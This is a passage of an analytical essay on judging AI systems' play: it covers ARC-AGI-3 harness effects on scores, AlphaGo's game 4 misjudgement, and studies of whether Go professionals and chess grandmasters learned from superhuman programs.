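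OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. It also changed both settings at once, so the result does not show how much each one helped. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later confirmed that memory features of this kind can make a very large difference.

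This would have been hard to find by reading a record of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding models to compare the tested models' reasoning with a strategy researchers had written for each public game. This method can show where a model lost track of a game. It is less suited to showing whether the model reasoned badly or the harness had removed something the model needed. Researchers can test that by changing the harness.

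ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's complaint by defending its standard approach as a way to compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to keep the Standard harness, although a common setup can still suit some models better than others. The Provider Adapter score better shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. It also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because human testers could remember what they had just been thinking.

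Astra's 62.7% score shows that it plays much worse when it has to rely on its own notes. Concluding more broadly that it was bad at learning new games would have been a false alarm, because with the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its higher score with that harness didn't come from exploiting the test, since preserving the model's reasoning gives it no answers or extra moves.

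ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG that let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, plan fights and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

Other models have since reached similar scores. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Scores on this list are not always comparable. The 99.95% for GPT-6 matches Astra's result on the Provider Adapter harness, while the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 comes from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared these two figures without mentioning the difference. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

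## The program's own estimates and what people can learn from its moves

Developers can save a program's win-probability estimates along with the moves of a game. This record can help show whether the program's calculations accounted for a move's consequences or missed them. But the estimates come from the same networks and search that chose the move, so they are better evidence of why the program chose it than of whether it was good.

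### Close calls and sudden drops

If a program gives its own move a win probability of 52.3% and the usual human move 52.0%, the choice is probably a matter of taste, and a commentator who calls either move a mistake is probably wrong. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made a similar assumption when they looked for the ideas behind AlphaZero's chess moves in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. If two lines of play had similar estimates and the search had visited them about equally often, they treated the choice as arbitrary and ignored it.

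The number of visits matters because a search mostly examines the moves it already rates highly. If the program has examined its own move 9,000 times and the human move 50 times, its estimate for the human move is crude. An analyst can fix this by making the program examine both moves equally. Even then, estimates close to 0% or 100% are little help.

Sudden drops are harder to interpret, because a program with accurate estimates will still lose some games from good positions. Suppose a program's estimates are accurate and it currently has a 70% chance of winning. Let x be the share of such games in which the estimate later falls to 10% or lower. The program wins at most 10% of those games, and it cannot win more than all of the others, so:

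0.7 ≤ 0.1x + (1 − x), which means x ≤ 1/3

A collapse from 70% could therefore happen in up to a third of games even if the estimates are accurate. For a collapse from 99%, the limit is about 1.1%. A single collapse from 70% is weak evidence that the estimates are wrong, but KataGo's repeated collapses from above 99% in the ring games show that its estimates were wrong there.

The timing of a drop in the program's estimate also helps explain the drop. If the estimate falls just after a reply that the program considered very unlikely, the program probably overlooked that reply. If it falls while the opponent is making the moves the program expected, the earlier estimate was probably too high.

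### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

Lee had already lost the match when he played the fourth game. In *Mastering the Game of Go*, a University of Alberta lecture given before game 5, Müller explains that Lee took a lot of territory and then staked the game on invading the centre. He came very close to losing everything there before he found move 78, which combined several threats that worked only together. Müller thought AlphaGo needed to compromise at this point, but it tried to keep everything and made its position much worse.

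Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 and did not realise it until move 87. According to NPR (2016), he then clarified that he meant only the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

AlphaGo's policy network had given Lee's surprising move, move 78, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The value network's output was still high at move 79 and collapsed only after Lee had made four more moves. The delay suggests that the network misjudged the position even when its input included move 78, although Hassabis did not say whether AlphaGo had predicted Lee's next four moves.

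The two figures he gave do not prove that move 79 was the decisive error. If AlphaGo still had a good reply to move 78, an estimate of 70% might have been reasonable, and AlphaGo could have lost the game at move 81, 83 or 85. Müller's description fits either one mistake or several. A reference engine could help narrow down which moves were mistakes.

In game 4, the value network's estimate stayed high for several moves after a real mistake. This also makes AlphaGo's steady estimate in game 5 weaker evidence that it had not overlooked the loss of its group.

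### Why AlphaGo's later moves looked so bad

Kierulf lists moves 87 and 161 among the threats that Lee could easily refute. The value network's output also fell at move 87, so at least one of the poor threats came just as AlphaGo's prospects collapsed. This fits Kierulf's explanation that the search counted continuations in which Lee ignored these threats in their favor.

A made-up example shows why this fault could appear only when a program is behind. Suppose a threat lowers the program's chance of winning by 2 percentage points if the opponent answers it, but makes that chance 95% if the opponent plays elsewhere, which happens in 5% of the search's simulations.

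| Win probability without the threat | With the threat, if the opponent answers | Average in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 0.95 × 68% + 0.05 × 95% = 69.4% |
| 20% | 18% | 0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 95% = 21.9% |

The search rejects the threat when the program is ahead and chooses it when the program is behind. A competent opponent will answer, so the threat loses 2 points whether the program is ahead or behind. Kierulf argues that the search should assume here that the opponent will answer correctly, instead of averaging, because responding is a yes-or-no decision and not a matter of chance.

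AlphaGo's misjudgement around move 79 therefore contributed more to the defeat than the threats did. The threats reduced AlphaGo's chances of a comeback, but they are poor evidence of how well it played when it had a reasonable chance of winning.

Kierulf also describes a remedy that his own program, SmartGo, uses. When SmartGo is behind, it adjusts komi internally until it has a good chance of winning. It then plays sensible moves that would lose by a few points, and can still win if the opponent makes a mistake.

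Researchers could use the same adjustment as a test. If a program's silly threats disappear when it receives enough extra points to make the game even, they probably came from the way it handles losing positions. If the threats continue, the program may be misreading them. The test requires a program that can evaluate positions under different komi values. Kierulf thought the adjustment would work badly for AlphaGo because, as he understood it, the value network had learned to recognise who was ahead but not by how much.

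A high estimate of the program's winning chances does not show that a strange move is sound, because a blind spot affects the estimate as well as the move. Researchers can check how often a program wins from positions where it estimates a 70% chance of winning, but its estimates can be accurate on average even if it always misjudges a rare type of position.

### Whether professionals improved

Another way to assess a program's unfamiliar moves is to find out whether people play better after studying them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used the first 60 moves of each game and had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision. Their measure of quality was:

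decision quality = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's choice − win probability after the human's choice)

If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional's move scores 97.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that created a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. A game that first became new at move 10 would score 50, and one that became new earlier would score higher. The score tends to fall over the years because the database keeps growing, so players have to go further into a game to reach a new sequence.

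Decision quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose substantially. Novelty also increased sharply, despite the growing database. The table shows how much decision quality differed, on average, from that of ordinary moves made before superhuman programs appeared. The differences are in percentage points of win probability, adjusted for the player and the move number.

| Period | Ordinary moves | Moves that made a game new |
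|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

New moves improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as ordinary moves did. But in the later period they still scored about 0.1 points below ordinary moves, so novelty alone was not a sign of a good move.

Shin and colleagues also tested whether the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other moves also rose. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose too, although 99% of games no longer followed any earlier sequence by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the older part of the database barely changed the rise in novelty. The professionals had apparently learned something they could use in unfamiliar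 positions.

### The problem with using KataGo as the judge

The professionals may partly have learned KataGo's preferences. Suppose KataGo overrates a certain corner move by 2 percentage points, and other programs trained in a similar way do the same. Professionals who copy the move from those programs will get higher grades from KataGo without playing any better. The tests for memorisation do not rule this out, because a player can learn a program's mistaken preference and apply it in new positions.

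KataGo is so much stronger than humans that its grades are probably right on average, and shared errors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But these errors could still make a particular move look better than it is. To check, researchers could regrade the games with a program trained by a different method. They could also test whether players who adopted the move early won more often against equally rated players who had not.

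A natural experiment helps test whether the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, did not improve significantly, whereas players with access did. Another study it summarises found that move quality began to rise after a free program appeared in 2017 and levelled off about 2 percentage points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. These comparisons make it more likely that the programs were responsible, but the circularity remains if a similar program graded the moves.

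Evidence from before 2016 avoids part of the problem, because nobody could yet copy a superhuman program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes research that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the program's choices more often over time. Since AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, this agreement suggests that human practice and self-play were independently finding many of the same good moves. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available, but copying could explain that rise.

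### Fashion among professionals

Professionals' results depend on the moves they choose, so their adoption of a program's move is some evidence that the move is good. However, players also follow prestigious colleagues and popular trends. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, gives an example that doesn't involve programs. An eighth move in one opening grew increasingly popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s, with a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor compared with the alternatives, and it disappeared from professional play shortly afterwards.

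Go Seigen may have been right that the move was bad, but its disappearance does not independently confirm this, because players dropped it after his verdict even though its results had been respectable. Beheim also cites his earlier research, which found that Go players choose some moves because they are popular, even after accounting for how well the moves perform and what the players preferred before.

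Since 2016, programs have had the kind of prestige that Go Seigen had, and that prestige could lead professionals to adopt a program's bad habits as well as its good ones. The evidence for TD-Gammon's backgammon openings was better because rollouts and tournament results also supported them. Without such support, researchers could at least check whether professionals still play a move after the initial enthusiasm has passed and opponents have had time to prepare against it.

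Beheim analysed 118,348 Go games between humans from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change later returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings emerged. These findings are compatible with Shin and colleagues' results, because players can begin with a familiar pair of moves and then try something new.

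Beheim's results also support many of the older human openings. Programs that trained without human games arrived at broadly the same families of openings that professionals already used. In 2016, it was a mistake to blame every difference between AlphaGo's play and human practice on either side alone.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can copy a move without understanding it. Schut and colleagues tested whether strong players could learn an idea from AlphaZero's moves and apply it in positions they had not seen. They started with chess positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They then looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished AlphaZero's chosen line of play from worse lines in the same search.

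They represented each pattern, which they called a concept, as a list of numbers v. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal activations at the same step of the preferred and worse lines, v had to satisfy:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Many lists would satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours lists with many zeros. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

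The researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another program, an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this early version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The researchers then compared the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both stages.

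Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the experiment. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles alone, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

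| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | New puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a move looks pointless until its purpose is clear. A grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural developing square. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to e3. This drew Black's pawn to h6, which weakened the defences around Black's king. In AlphaZero's main line, White could later sacrifice the queen and stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn on h6. Other players can check this explanation on the board or with another engine, which makes it much better evidence than AlphaZero's choice of the move.

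### How far the grandmasters' gains can be trusted

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that error seems too small. Given the total gain of 11 puzzles and the number of concepts on which scores rose and fell, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which still suggests an improvement, but much less conclusively than the published figure does.

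The experiment also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages may have prompted the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. When they taught the student program, random positions from AlphaZero's games helped less than the chosen examples. A similar comparison with human players would show whether the concepts themselves made the difference. The researchers describe their small experiment as a proof of concept.

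Even a large and certain gain would show mainly that the grandmasters had become better at finding AlphaZero's moves. That would be evidence that the moves weren't random blunders, since random blunders have no pattern to learn. But a program can make the same mistake consistently, and people could learn that pattern too. Grading the grandmasters' answers with an independent engine would help show whether they had improved at chess or only at imitating AlphaZero.

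People's failure to learn a move is also weak evidence that the move is bad. The grandmasters missed more than half of the final puzzles, but they had seen only four examples of each concept and had limited time. Some moves may depend on calculations that a program can do reliably and a human cannot. Such a move can be right for the program but a poor choice for a person who would misplay the moves that follow.

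People may also understand a move and decide against it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters sometimes named AlphaZero's move but chose another. The 2025 paper suggests that human and machine choices differ partly because AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas a human player may try to exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. Some moves are also correct whether or not anyone can learn them. For example, two bishops would still beat a knight in nearly every position if no human ever mastered the technique.
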